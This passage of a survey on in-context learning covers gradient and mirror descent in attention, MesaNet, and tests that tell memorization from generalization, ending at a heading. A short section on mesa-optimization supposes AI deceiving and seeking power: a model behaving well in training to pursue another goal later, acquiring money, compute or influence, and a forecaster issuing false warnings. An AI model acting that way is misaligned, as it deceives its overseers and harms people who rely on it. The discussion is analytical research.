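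The critic had a stronger objection to a paper by Dai and colleagues, which argued that GPT models learn in context through gradient descent. The paper starts from the fact that a gradient update to a linear layer can be written as linear attention. It then applies the equation in reverse and treats the output of any attention layer as a gradient update. This rearrangement works whatever the weights are, so it would also apply to an untrained network that learned nothing from its context. To show that a network optimizes something, researchers have to identify an objective that its computation improves.

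*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) examines the question for pretrained models. Proofs that a transformer *can* perform gradient descent don't show that pretrained models do, and neither do experiments on small networks trained for regression.

### Kernel gradient descent and mirror descent

More recent work has removed some of the simplifications. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) used softmax attention and classification instead of linear attention and regression. In the main experiment, each context contained 100 labelled points from five classes, and the network had to classify another point. The positions of the classes changed with every context.

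Dragutinović and colleagues proved that one layer of softmax attention can perform a step of kernel gradient descent. A kernel is a measure of similarity, which here falls smoothly as the distance between two points grows. Suppose three examples have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the new point, and the first belongs to class A and the others to class B. One step of kernel gradient descent from zero gives scores proportional to 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. Softmax attention also divides by the total similarity, 1.5, which gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. When many examples lie near the new point, the total is larger and each example counts for less. They therefore describe the layer as having a learning rate that adapts to the context.

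Trained layers closely matched this procedure in individual contexts. Most of their behaviour depended on two numbers, one for the kernel width and one for the learning rate. The adaptive learning rate helped little when the width was poorly chosen. A constant learning rate with the best width gave nearly as high accuracy but less confident predictions. Some networks instead learned to attend to the most distant points and rule out those points' labels. The experiments used single-layer networks with no feed-forward component, so they don't show what deeper networks do.

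The same calculation can also be described as a vote in which similar examples count for more. Calling it gradient descent is mathematically correct, but that doesn't mean the procedure performs a search. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that even induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. If one step of gradient descent is enough to make a network an optimizer, the term "optimizer" covers most ways of comparing a new item with earlier ones.

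*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task that requires both stored knowledge and learning from context. Each new token depends on one of the last m tokens, which the generating process picks at random. The probability of picking each of these m positions varies from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer the probabilities from context. The rule that links the chosen token to the new one is always the same, so the network can store it in its weights.

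Mirror descent is a version of gradient descent that suits probabilities, because it keeps them positive and makes them add up to one. Starting from equal probabilities, one step gives

λ_g = exp(βr_g) / [exp(βr₁) + … + exp(βr_m)]

where λ_g is the estimated probability that a token depends on the one g places back, β sets the size of the step, and r_g is the average share of the credit that this position gets for the tokens so far. If there are two positions with average shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and β is 5, the new probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

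D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer that performs this step. The first layer assigns credit, the second averages it over the sequence, and the third uses the resulting probabilities to predict the next token. Trained three-layer networks had similar attention patterns and about the same accuracy. In the simplified transformers they examined most closely, the first layer had also learned the fixed rule linking tokens. Because the internal parts agree, this is stronger evidence than similar errors alone would be. A five-layer network performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. The researchers call this "a performance comparison, not a convergence or optimality claim".

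Their analysis also shows why a good predictor might not finish the optimization. Repeating mirror descent until it converges gives the probabilities that best fit the context, but the ideal Bayesian average predicts better, and stopping after a few steps gives probabilities closer to that average. Since training improves prediction, it can favour a network that stops before it has minimized its apparent objective.

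### An optimizer that designers build in

In these experiments, researchers had to infer an optimizer from a trained network, but *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one built in. The model replaces ordinary attention with a layer that solves a ridge regression problem at every token. The problem's examples are the keys and values from earlier in the text, and older ones can count for less. The layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step.

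The idea of a layer that solves least squares directly came from the 2023 experiments on sequences. If transformers approximate the solution over many layers, such a layer should do better. In those experiments, a two-layer network that included one outperformed standard seven-layer transformers. The original version was too slow to scale because it processed the sequence one item at a time, so the 2025 paper developed a version that can process many positions in parallel.

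Von Oswald and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. At the largest size, MesaNet predicted text about as well on average as a comparable transformer, and better than the other purely recurrent models tested. It did better than the transformer at unscrambling words after 100 examples, but worse at retrieving information from its context, where it averaged 41.8% and the transformer averaged 52.3%. MesaNet also needs more computation at run time to solve the regression problems.

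The solver can adjust the number of steps to the text. A fixed 30 steps per problem was often more than necessary. When the solver instead stopped at a set level of accuracy, it averaged about nine steps and predicted equally well. Some attention heads needed more steps as the text grew longer, while others needed few at any length.

MesaNet thus contains an explicit objective and a procedure that works towards its minimum. It meets the strict definition more clearly than a single attention layer does, although the conjugate gradient method doesn't compare a list of options either. But as von Oswald and colleagues point out, the designers supply the optimizer, and training determines which regression problems it solves. The solvers are also parts of a larger network, whereas Hubinger and colleagues apply "mesa-optimizer" to the trained model as a whole. A language model can contain many small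 optimizers without being an agent that optimizes the text it produces.

### Fitting the examples or pursuing an outcome

The objective in ridge regression is defined over the examples in the context. The network adjusts its estimate to fit these examples and cannot improve the fit by changing them. By contrast, an agent that pursues an outcome in the world chooses actions for their expected effects.

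A traffic forecasting system could minimize its error in two ways. It could fit a model to recent measurements and report the model's predictions, in which case its objective is only to fit the data. If it instead chose forecasts to reduce its future errors, it might publish a false warning that kept drivers at home and made traffic easier to predict.

Several alignment concerns, such as unpredictable behaviour after a long context, can arise even if a model has no objective about the world. A fitting procedure can also be wrong for a new kind of data. When the sequence networks of von Oswald and colleagues were given such data, they paired outputs with unrelated inputs. This is a mild example of a learned objective that worked in training and failed elsewhere.

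A model can appear to pursue the wrong goal without searching or representing an objective. In one simple environment, agents collect keys to open chests, and training can produce a small network that heads for the nearest key whether or not it needs another. Shah thinks most powerful AI systems are unlikely to be optimizers in the strict sense but expects this kind of failure to affect them anyway. Demski warns that a controller without internal search could be severely misaligned.

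Other concerns do depend on an objective about the world. A model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later needs a goal that concerns what happens after training, some understanding of how its behaviour affects training, and a way of choosing actions on that basis. The same applies to a model that seeks money, computing power or influence as a means to its goal. Demski considers explicit search the most worrying form of mesa-optimization because a searching system could model the world, including its own training, and plan accordingly.

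The experiments on gradient descent in transformers provide no evidence of such planning, because their objectives are squared errors and probabilities calculated from data the network has already received. Bandit agents come closer because their choices affect their rewards, but a running total of rewards can be enough to guide those choices. Signs of planning inside game-playing networks are more relevant, since a planner evaluates actions by their predicted results.

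## How to detect the transition

A network that estimates new rules and one that picks from a long stored list can make almost the same predictions, so no single score can distinguish them. Experimenters need several tests, each of which rules out a different explanation. The following order works when they can write down both the memorizing and the generalizing predictors.

1. Train networks on a grid of task counts and training lengths, so that a temporary stage of training doesn't pass for the final result.
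2. Compare errors on training tasks and new tasks as the context gets longer. This rules out networks that ignore the examples or can only identify stored tasks.
3. Measure how far the network's outputs are from those of the two predictors. This rules out equal average errors that come from different predictions.
4. Test tasks midway between training tasks, and compare the network with a blurred memorizing predictor. This rules out success that depends on a nearby stored task or on vague storage.
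5. Look for a loss barrier between the network and one trained on unlimited tasks. A low barrier makes it unlikely that the two reached similar outputs by unrelated solutions.
6. Add data for the same tasks, which separates a transition from a smooth crossover.
7. Examine the network's attention and remove connections, to find out which mechanism produces the outputs.

### The grid

Gibson and colleagues trained networks for a million steps each on sets of Markov chains that doubled in size from 8 to 1,024. They saved copies of every network at intervals that lengthened during training, because some early phases are brief. Each set of chains contained all the smaller sets. Wurgaft and colleagues nested their tasks in the same way so they could follow how networks learn one particular task as the number of other tasks grows.

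Near a threshold, each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. Because each network in Gibson and colleagues' experiments either formed an induction head or didn't, averaging the runs would produce a smooth curve that describes none of them. The threshold also varied across their 16 seeds, so they aligned the curves at each seed's threshold before comparing them.

### Errors on seen and unseen tasks

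Test sequences should have new inputs and noise, even when they come from training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues used 500 sequences from training tasks and 500 from new tasks, each with a different rule.

The next step is to plot the error against the number of examples. In the case with four stored slopes and a new slope of 1.4, the memorizing predictor's slope stays off by 0.6 however many examples it receives, while the error of ridge regression keeps shrinking. On a training task, both errors shrink. A network that predicts from a stored average doesn't improve with more examples on either new or training tasks.

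The gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks can mislead on its own. For example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.3 if the error on new tasks drops from 0.6 to 0.4, but also if the error on training tasks rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Gu and colleagues found both effects when more training tasks narrowed the gap for their two networks. The kernel learner, which expands its inputs into many features before attention, became less accurate on its training tasks as it improved on new ones. For the feature learner, which applies attention to the original inputs, the main effect was an improvement on new tasks. Bai and Huang treat a relative gap of 5 as a rough boundary between memorizing and generalizing, which is convenient for comparing runs but doesn't show which error changed.

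An average can also hide a few memorized tasks. If a network has memorized 100 of its 1,000 tasks and gains 0.05 on each, its average gain is only 0.005. Gibson and colleagues therefore scored each chain separately, subtracting the general predictor's loss from the network's. A negative score suggests memorization but can also occur by chance. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained three networks on an unlimited supply of chains and scored them on 10,000 fixed ones. These scores typically varied by about 0.001, so they counted a chain as memorized only if its score was below −0.001.

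### Relative distance

Equal errors don't prove that a network makes the same predictions as a reference predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues compare the predictions themselves. If h is the network, Gen the generalizing predictor, Mem the memorizing predictor and d a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, then

r = [d(h, Gen) − d(h, Mem)] / d(Gen, Mem)

relative distance = (r + 1)/2

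The scale runs from 0 for the generalizing predictor to 1 for the memorizing one. For regression, d is the mean squared difference. For urns and classification, it is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

In the case with two coefficients, the memorizing predictor predicted 1 and ridge regression predicted 1.68. Suppose a network outputs 1.5. The squared difference is 0.032 between the network and ridge regression, 0.25 between the network and the memorizing predictor, and 0.462 between the two predictors. Then r is −0.47 and the relative distance is 0.26, so the network's output lies about a quarter of the way from ridge regression to the memorizing predictor. In a real test, d is an average over many sequences.

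The formula assumes the network lies on a line between the two predictors. A network that always outputs 0 is not on that line. Its squared differences from the two predictors are 2.82 and 1, which give a relative distance of 2.47. Wurgaft and colleagues set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, so this network would count as a perfect memorizer although it has stored no tasks. They note that such cases are rare but occur early in regression training, when a network may give the same output for every input.

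To detect such cases, an experimenter can mix the two predictors in the proportions that the relative distance implies and compare the mixture's outputs with the network's. For the network that outputs 1.5, the mixture is 26% memorizing and 74% ridge regression, which also gives 1.5. For the network that always outputs 0, the mixture gives 1. Wurgaft and colleagues apply their theory only once the difference between the mixture and the network has fallen to the lowest 10% of its range in regression, or the lowest 20% in the other two problems.

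Relative distance is also unreliable when the two predictors give nearly the same output. If their outputs differ by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the network's output shifts the relative distance by half its scale. The absolute distances should always be reported with the relative distance. They also show whether a network is moving away from the generalizing predictor or merely approaching the memorizing one faster, the point at issue in the dispute over whether generalization lasts.

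When there are more than two candidate predictors, the network needs to be compared with each one. Gibson and colleagues measured the divergence from all four of their predictors, weighting training chains and new chains equally. Some networks trained on many chains resembled both predictors that use only state frequencies, because both assign roughly equal probabilities to all states.

### Midpoints, blurred lists and loss barriers

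A model that has only memorized its training tasks can still handle a new task that happens to lie close to one of them. Raventós and colleagues avoided this problem by testing tasks on a path between two training tasks. For training tasks w₁ and w₂, they took the mixture αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, with α between 0 and 1, and rescaled it to the average length of the two. Without rescaling, tasks near the middle would be unusually short. For example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling. A memorizing predictor that has stored only these two tasks can't produce this task, because the coefficients it predicts with always add up to 1.

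They averaged the results over many pairs of tasks:

- With 32 training tasks, the network did no better than the memorizing predictor anywhere on the path, and much worse than ridge regression in the middle.
- With 1,024, it beat the memorizing predictor in the middle but did not match ridge regression.
- With 32,768, just above the threshold, it matched ridge regression even in the middle.

A model that does well on tasks between the ones it stored may still be memorizing, but imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smoothed memorizing predictor, which replaces each stored task with a small bell curve centred on it. With zero width, this is the ordinary memorizing predictor, and if the width is too large, the curves cover tasks far more varied than the real ones. The researchers searched for the width that worked best on new tasks.

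The example with four stored slopes shows why this control is necessary. When the true slope was 1.4, the ordinary memorizing predictor estimated 1.97. Replacing each stored slope with a bell curve of variance 0.25 changed the estimate to 1.40. Blurring alone can therefore handle a new task in one dimension.

In eight dimensions, the transformer outperformed the best smoothed predictor on new tasks when trained on 8,192 or more tasks. This rules out a stored list of tasks that are all blurred equally in every direction. The test doesn't cover a network that stores some tasks more precisely than others.

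The third control compares weights instead of outputs. The loss barrier between two networks is the loss of the network made by averaging their weights, minus the average of their losses. If the losses are 0.30 and 0.34 and the averaged network has a loss of 0.33, the barrier is 0.01. If the averaged network has a loss of 0.90, the barrier is 0.58, and the two networks lie in different low-loss regions.

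Raventós and colleagues trained four small transformers for each number of tasks and four on unlimited tasks. All had the same starting weights, inputs and noise, and differed only in their tasks. Keeping everything else the same matters because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then give a poor network. The researchers measured each loss barrier on the finite-task network's own training tasks, and used the barriers between pairs of unlimited-task networks as a baseline.

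The loss barriers became small only at about 8,000 tasks, well above this small network's threshold. The test therefore supports the idea that networks trained on many tasks find the same kind of solution as networks trained on unlimited tasks, but it doesn't locate the threshold precisely.

### Why a transition should sharpen

A gradual shift in a network's predictions toward those of ridge regression is weak evidence of a transition, because a network that always memorized would show a gradual shift too as its list of memorized tasks grew.

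Giving the network more data for the same tasks helps distinguish a transition from a smooth crossover. In a smooth crossover, the extra data moves the network towards the memorizing predictor at every task count. In a transition, this happens only below the threshold. Above it, more data moves the network away from that predictor, which makes the curve steeper.

Raventós and colleagues locate the threshold by plotting networks' squared distance from ridge regression on new tasks for two batch sizes and finding where the curves cross. Suppose this distance is 0.020 for a network trained on 10,000 tasks and 0.010 for one trained on 40,000. If twice as much data changes the distances to 0.026 and 0.007, the first network has moved away from ridge regression and the second has moved closer, so the threshold lies somewhere between the two task counts. If the distances change to 0.026 and 0.014,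 both networks have moved away, and there is no sign of a threshold in this range.

A steep transition is not enough to show that a threshold is permanent. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also implies a rapid change at the boundary between memorizing and generalizing, and they found one in trained transformers. In their account, however, the boundary moves to higher task counts as training continues, whereas a permanent threshold stays at the same count.

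This difference is hard to measure. If the time needed to memorize grew as the cube of the number of tasks, eight times as much data would only double the number of tasks at the boundary, which is one step on a grid that doubles the task count each time. Raventós and colleagues found a stable crossing over at most an eightfold increase in data, which is good evidence against a boundary that moves quickly but not against one that moves slowly.

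### What attention shows

In their Markov chain networks, Gibson and colleagues used four measurements of attention, which a network distributes over earlier positions as weights that add up to one:

- Previous-state attention is the average weight that the first layer gives to the state just before the current one. It is 1 if the layer attends to nothing else.
- Match attention is the total weight that the second layer gives to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In the sequence A B C A D A B C A, these are the B, D and B after the earlier As. If they receive weights of 0.3 each, match attention is 0.9.
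- The spread of attention, measured separately for each layer, is the effective number of positions that the layer attends to. It equals e^H, where H is the entropy of the weights. Four equal weights give a spread of 4, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

Together, these measurements separate most of the four phases.

| Phase | Previous-state attention | Match attention | Spread |
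|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ (general, from frequencies) | Low | Low | Wide in the first layer |
| M₁ (stored chains, from frequencies) | Low | Low | Wide in the first layer |
| M₂ (stored chains, from transitions) | High | Low | Narrow in the first layer, wide in the second |
| G₂ (general, from transitions) | High | High | Narrow in both layers |

Gibson and colleagues counted an induction head as present when match attention exceeded 0.45. This cutoff seems reasonable, because the lowest loss that networks reached on new chains dropped sharply at the same number of training chains at which match attention passed 0.45.

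G₁ and M₁ both average over the whole sequence, so attention can't separate them, but removing connections can. In G₁, removing the connections that carry the current state hardly changes the prediction, because the network uses only overall frequencies. In M₁, the network needs the current state to look up the right probabilities in the stored chain, and it uses both feed-forward layers for this lookup.

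### Checking a circuit by removing connections

Gibson and colleagues measured a connection's importance by how much the predictions changed when they replaced its signal with an average. They kept the connections whose normalized importance exceeded 0.25, then tested whether these were enough by removing all the others at once. They also added or removed single connections to check the circuit for missing or unnecessary ones.

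After small corrections, the reduced networks kept much of their performance. Removing any remaining connection made them worse, and adding one helped little. The first stage alone would have given a slightly wrong circuit. In G₂, for example, the later tests removed one connection and added another.

The method worked less well for some memorizing networks. The M₂ circuit came from a network trained on 32 chains. When networks were trained on 64 or 128 chains, their reduced versions performed poorly, and adding single connections helped only a little. But exchanging task vectors between sequences still changed the predictions as expected. The evidence that these networks use a task vector is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly which connections they use.

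### When two mechanisms give the same outputs

Internal tests are most useful when different mechanisms produce the same predictions. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to attend equally to every position, which prevented the network from forming an induction head. When wide enough, the network still passed through all four phases, including the one in which it accurately predicts new chains from transitions.

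Such a network has low match attention and a wide spread in its second layer, just like M₂, so attention alone would suggest that it memorizes. Its outputs show that it generalizes, but not that it works differently from an induction head. This difference helps predict where the ability will fail. The averaging mechanism needs a task vector of about 100 numbers for ten states and about 400 for twenty, so a network that uses it could lose the ability as the number of states grows, even if there are plenty of chains.

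The contents of the task vector are another clue. Gibson and colleagues trained linear readouts to recover either the chain's identity or the sequence's transition frequencies from the vector. Because identity and frequencies each carry some information about the other, they compared the results with readouts from vectors optimized for only one of the two. The M₂ vectors held extra information about chain identity when the number of chains was small enough for the vectors' width, but they never held extra information about transition frequencies. This supports the view that M₂ recognizes stored chains instead of measuring new ones.

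### What the results allow an experimenter to conclude

The table applies to regression, but the same reasoning works for other problems with two reference predictors.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Error falls with context on training tasks but levels off on new ones; relative distance is near 1 | The network identifies stored tasks |
| Errors on both kinds of task are similar and high; the network matches neither predictor nor a mixture | Training is too short, or the network uses another procedure |
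| The network matches ridge regression, but so does the memorizing predictor | The test can't distinguish them; use fewer tasks or more coefficients |
| The network matches ridge regression at midpoints, but more data moves it away | Generalization is probably temporary |
| The network matches ridge regression at midpoints, and more data moves it closer | The network generalizes within this family, at least for the training lengths tested |
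| Outputs match ridge regression, but the mechanism is unknown | The network is a general learner for this family, but may not be an optimizer |

### Undertraining

A network can appear to generalize because it hasn't had time to memorize. At the start of training, it does equally badly on training tasks and new ones, so the performance gap between them is near zero. Later, its predictions may be close to those of ridge regression only because it has seen few examples of each task.

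A network trained on unlimited tasks is a useful comparison because it has no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Raventós and colleagues found that small networks above the threshold followed nearly the same learning curve as the unlimited-task network and ended with similar accuracy, even with four times as much training. The longer runs did not move the threshold, which suggests that these networks were not simply undertrained.

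### Testing before the network reverts

An experimenter who stops training at the best result on new tasks will miss any later return to memorizing. Cagnetta and Christensen show in a topic model that greater task diversity delays this return. Doubling the number of topics doubles the amount of data at which the specialized solution replaces the general one, so a training run long enough to show the change with 100 topics may be too short with 200.

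A training loss below that of the best general predictor, which Gibson and colleagues used as the sign of memorization, can be an early warning. The network may still perform well on new tasks at that point but soon get worse at them.

### Generality within one family

Even a network that passes every test is general only relative to a family of tasks. Ridge regression can learn any new line but not a curve. Suppose the output is the square of the input, and the context pairs 1 with 1 and 2 with 4. With σ² still at 0.25, ridge regression estimates a slope of 9/5.25, or 1.71, and predicts 5.1 for the input 3 instead of 9. More examples don't solve the problem. If the inputs come from a bell curve centred at zero, the estimated slope approaches zero as examples are added, because the positive and negative inputs cancel out.

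A "new task" can therefore be another draw from the distribution that produced the training tasks, as in the standard test, or a task that this distribution could never produce. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the second case, defining diversity using low-dimensional subspaces, which are sets of directions in which tasks can vary. It proves that diverse training can let a model generalize to regions where the training distribution has zero probability density, and reports experiments extending the result to transformers such as GPT-2.

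For example, if every training task uses either the first coefficient or the second, a task that uses both has zero probability under the training distribution. Linear attention can still solve it because it has learned both directions. But the new task is still linear, so solving it doesn't show that the model can fit curves. Researchers who claim generality should state which families the training and test tasks came from.

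### When no reference predictor is available

For many problems, nobody can write down the best general predictor. A network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks can be used instead. In their Laplace experiment, Raventós and colleagues trained such a network for 500,000 steps with 512 sequences per step.

The reference network may not have learned the best procedure, so a network that matches it could share its mistakes. Training several reference networks with different seeds would show how much of a difference is due to chance, as in the memorization scores of Gibson and colleagues.

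If the memorizing predictor also needs a substitute, an experimenter could train a network that receives each task's identity as an extra input. Its loss would be a rough lower limit on the loss of a network that has to identify the task first, although the substitute could also have learned imperfectly. The relative distance and the blurred list rely on predictor formulas, but the comparison of seen and unseen tasks, the test with more data per task and the loss barriers do not.

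All of these substitutes require a way to generate new tasks and tell them apart from the training tasks. Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of its tasks, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity.

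## Evidence from large language models and game-playing agents

Nobody has measured a task diversity threshold for a language model trained on ordinary text. Such text doesn't come with a list of tasks, so experimenters can't set the number of tasks or hold some back for testing. Instead, they have given language models rules that cannot have been in the training data and tracked when in training the models begin to follow them. Games allow more control, and networks trained on games also provide the best evidence of learned search.

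### Learning or recall in GPT-3

In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Given some solved problems in its input, it answered every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test correctly, about 80% of the three-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model was not simply repeating stored answers. But the examples may only have helped it recognize a task it had already learned, as Demski suspected, and OpenAI's researchers left that question open.

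Later experiments replaced the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones. For instance, a prompt might contain film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" at random and end with an unmarked review for the model to classify. Random labels often caused only a modest drop in accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks, as Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Context Sticks*. They should ruin a model's accuracy if it works out the rule from the examples.

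In 2023, Jane Pan and colleagues explained this by dividing in-context learning into two parts. Task recognition means working out from the examples which labels are possible, and task learning means working out which inputs go with which labels. A model can still recognize the task when the examples have random labels, but when meaningless symbols replace the labels, it has to rely on how the inputs and symbols are paired. They found that task recognition hardly improved with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both.

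Also in 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels, so that good reviews were marked "negative". Large models could follow the reversed labels, but small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. This is harder in one respect than learning a new line, because the model has to override the usual meaning of a word like "positive", while inputs in line fitting have no usual outputs.

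### Reversed labels in newer models

Newer small models still have trouble with reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label on three two-label tasks.

| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight reversed examples |
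|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

Llama gave the true label for nearly half of the reviews. It would have done so for fewer than 10% if it had learned the reversed rule as well as it knew the usual one, so it followed neither rule consistently. On the question pairs, eight examples with wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points. The examples can't have taught the model the correct pairing, so they probably helped with task recognition.

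Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot reverse their labels, and supports this with a "semantic override rate" of zero. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model and is not evidence for the conclusion. The accuracies support only the weaker conclusion that eight examples were not enough. One reversed example lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so further examples might have had more effect. However, earlier work cited in the paper found that small models had difficulty even with hundreds of examples.

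*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) seems to contradict this. It finds that all the models tested, including Mamba2, a recurrent model with 1.3 billion weights, could learn reversed labels on tasks that depend on understanding the context. Models with self-attention improved most as examples were added. But the study measures improvement, and a model that starts with the labels' usual meanings has a lot of room to improve. Llama's agreement with the reversed labels on SST-2 rose from about 10% to 53%, a large gain that is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

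*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on a task in which they must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. Models did badly with prompting alone. Changing their weights through fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the fine-tuning data also contained in-context examples. A model may therefore be able to represent the reversed rule but fail to adopt it from a few examples.

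### Copying and combining unseen material

Random sequences offer a cleaner test than familiar labels because a model can't have memorized them. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave language models a series of random tokens, then some unrelated tokens, then the start of the first series again, which the models had to continue. They tested Pythia models, which come in many sizes trained on the same text. Models with 410 million weights or more were at least 93% accurate. The 160-million-weight model scored between 45% and 60%, and the smallest ones scored below 8%.

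The models' copying was less general than these scores suggest. They copied rare tokens less accurately than common ones. For the largest Pythia model, accuracy had a correlation of about −0.76 with a token's position in the vocabulary, where later tokens tend to be rarer. Inserting ten random tokens into the pattern, different ones each time, cut that model's accuracy from 99.9% to 70.7%.

Another task was to copy the item at a given position in a list of four. The largest Pythia model was right 78% of the time for the first item and 90% for the last, but only 22% and 30% for the two in the middle. Choosing at random would give 25%. A program that could copy from any position would do equally well at all four. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorization nor an exact symbolic algorithm.

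Combining two rules is harder than copying. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) invented a small grammar for each prompt. For example, a made-up word takes *-il* for "small" or *-or* for "big", then *-um* for "one" or *-nak* for "many". The prompt defines these endings and shows three of the four combinations, including *zud-or-um* for one big *zud*. The model must then give the word for many big *wugs*. The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*, but copying both endings from the most similar example gives *wug-or-um*.

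The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the correct and copied answers. If these are 0.02 and 0.06, for example, the copied answer has 75% of their combined probability. Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70%, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Model size did not explain the difference, because Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B combined the rules.

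Even the models that copied used the question. When the researchers replaced the internal signal for the requested number with the signal for the other number, every model tended to switch to the matching form if the prompt had already shown that combination. The Pythia models rarely constructed a form that the prompt had not shown.

More realistic tests need longer contexts. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing invented or obscure material, such as the laws of a fictional country. Models had to use this material in 1,899 tasks. In February 2026, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on tasks where models had to discover patterns in data or work with a simulation. When the researchers removed the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the successes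 depended on the new information. The failures are harder to interpret, because trouble with long texts and instructions also caused some of them. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

### When the ability appears in training

Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly in language models early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same short period, the loss on later parts of a text fell sharply and the training curve showed a bump. This happened in models of many sizes, as long as they had more than one layer. The timing suggests that the heads caused the drop in loss, but for the larger models most of the evidence was correlational.

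In the largest Pythia model, Niu and colleagues found that the ability to copy random sequences appeared suddenly, between training steps 512 and 1,000 (about 1 to 2 billion tokens), and came first for common tokens. On more complex tasks, improvement was gradual and predictable. They note that the sudden change may have been less sharp than it looks, because few saved copies of the model cover that period.

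Combining rules takes far more training than copying. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with many saved copies, Yang, Guo and colleagues measured which words controlled the answer by blocking the model's attention to them one at a time. Three changes occurred in order:

1. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested number ("many") began to affect the answer more than the ending in the most similar example did.
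2. At about 1.5 trillion tokens, the model began to choose the correct form from four options more often than chance.
3. At about 3.6 trillion tokens, it could write the correct form without being given options.

Long before the second change, the model could copy the made-up word, recall each ending and produce the combinations shown in the prompt. So a model can have all the parts of a general procedure for a long time without putting them together. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the first change. The order was the same in two other training runs, OLMo-3 and Comma, but most of the runs examined never learned to combine the endings.

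The induction head was the general procedure in small Markov chain networks, but its role in language models is less clear. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled the induction heads in three models that were learning to predict artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

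Classification seems to depend on other heads as well. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) measured how each attention head affects the likelihood of the possible labels. A head that makes both "positive" and "negative" more likely than other words helps with task recognition, while one that favours the correct label over the other helps with task learning. In models such as Llama3-8B, the strongest tenth of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning. So in these tasks, induction heads seem mainly to help a model identify which labels are available.

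Some language-model heads also copy meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that copy whole words or concepts, working alongside the heads that copy single tokens. These concept-copying heads are responsible for tasks such as translating words. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The small networks had no equivalent of the concept-copying heads because their tokens had no meanings.

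### Changing what a language model practises

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested which kinds of text teach a model to combine rules. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, but replaced 3% of the data with artificial documents that contained definitions of new endings, followed by questions about them. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the probability had fallen from 82% to almost zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. By the end of training, it nearly always did. Training on a billion tokens that included ordinary passages defining terms had no such effect.

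It mattered that the artificial documents repeatedly required the model to use temporary definitions. They didn't have to leave out the requested combinations. In a smaller model, documents that had already shown every requested combination with a different word worked just as well. Suppressing the heads that favoured the copied answer did not help the model write the correct one, so copying was not just hiding a finished ability to combine rules.

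The new skill transferred little to other tasks. Five models with 7 or 8 billion weights became nearly perfect at the invented grammar after similar training, but did not improve overall on other tests of combining rules. In another experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that defined a term or rule and required the model to use it. Its accuracy with made-up labels rose by 17.6 points on one set of questions and 17.2 on another about encyclopedia topics, but it still failed at the invented grammar.

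This matches the small-network finding that a procedure can be general within one family of tasks and fail outside it. Every artificial document had new endings, so memorizing them could not help the model with the next document. That was enough for the model to learn a general rule about endings, but not a general ability to follow definitions.

### Why text has no task count

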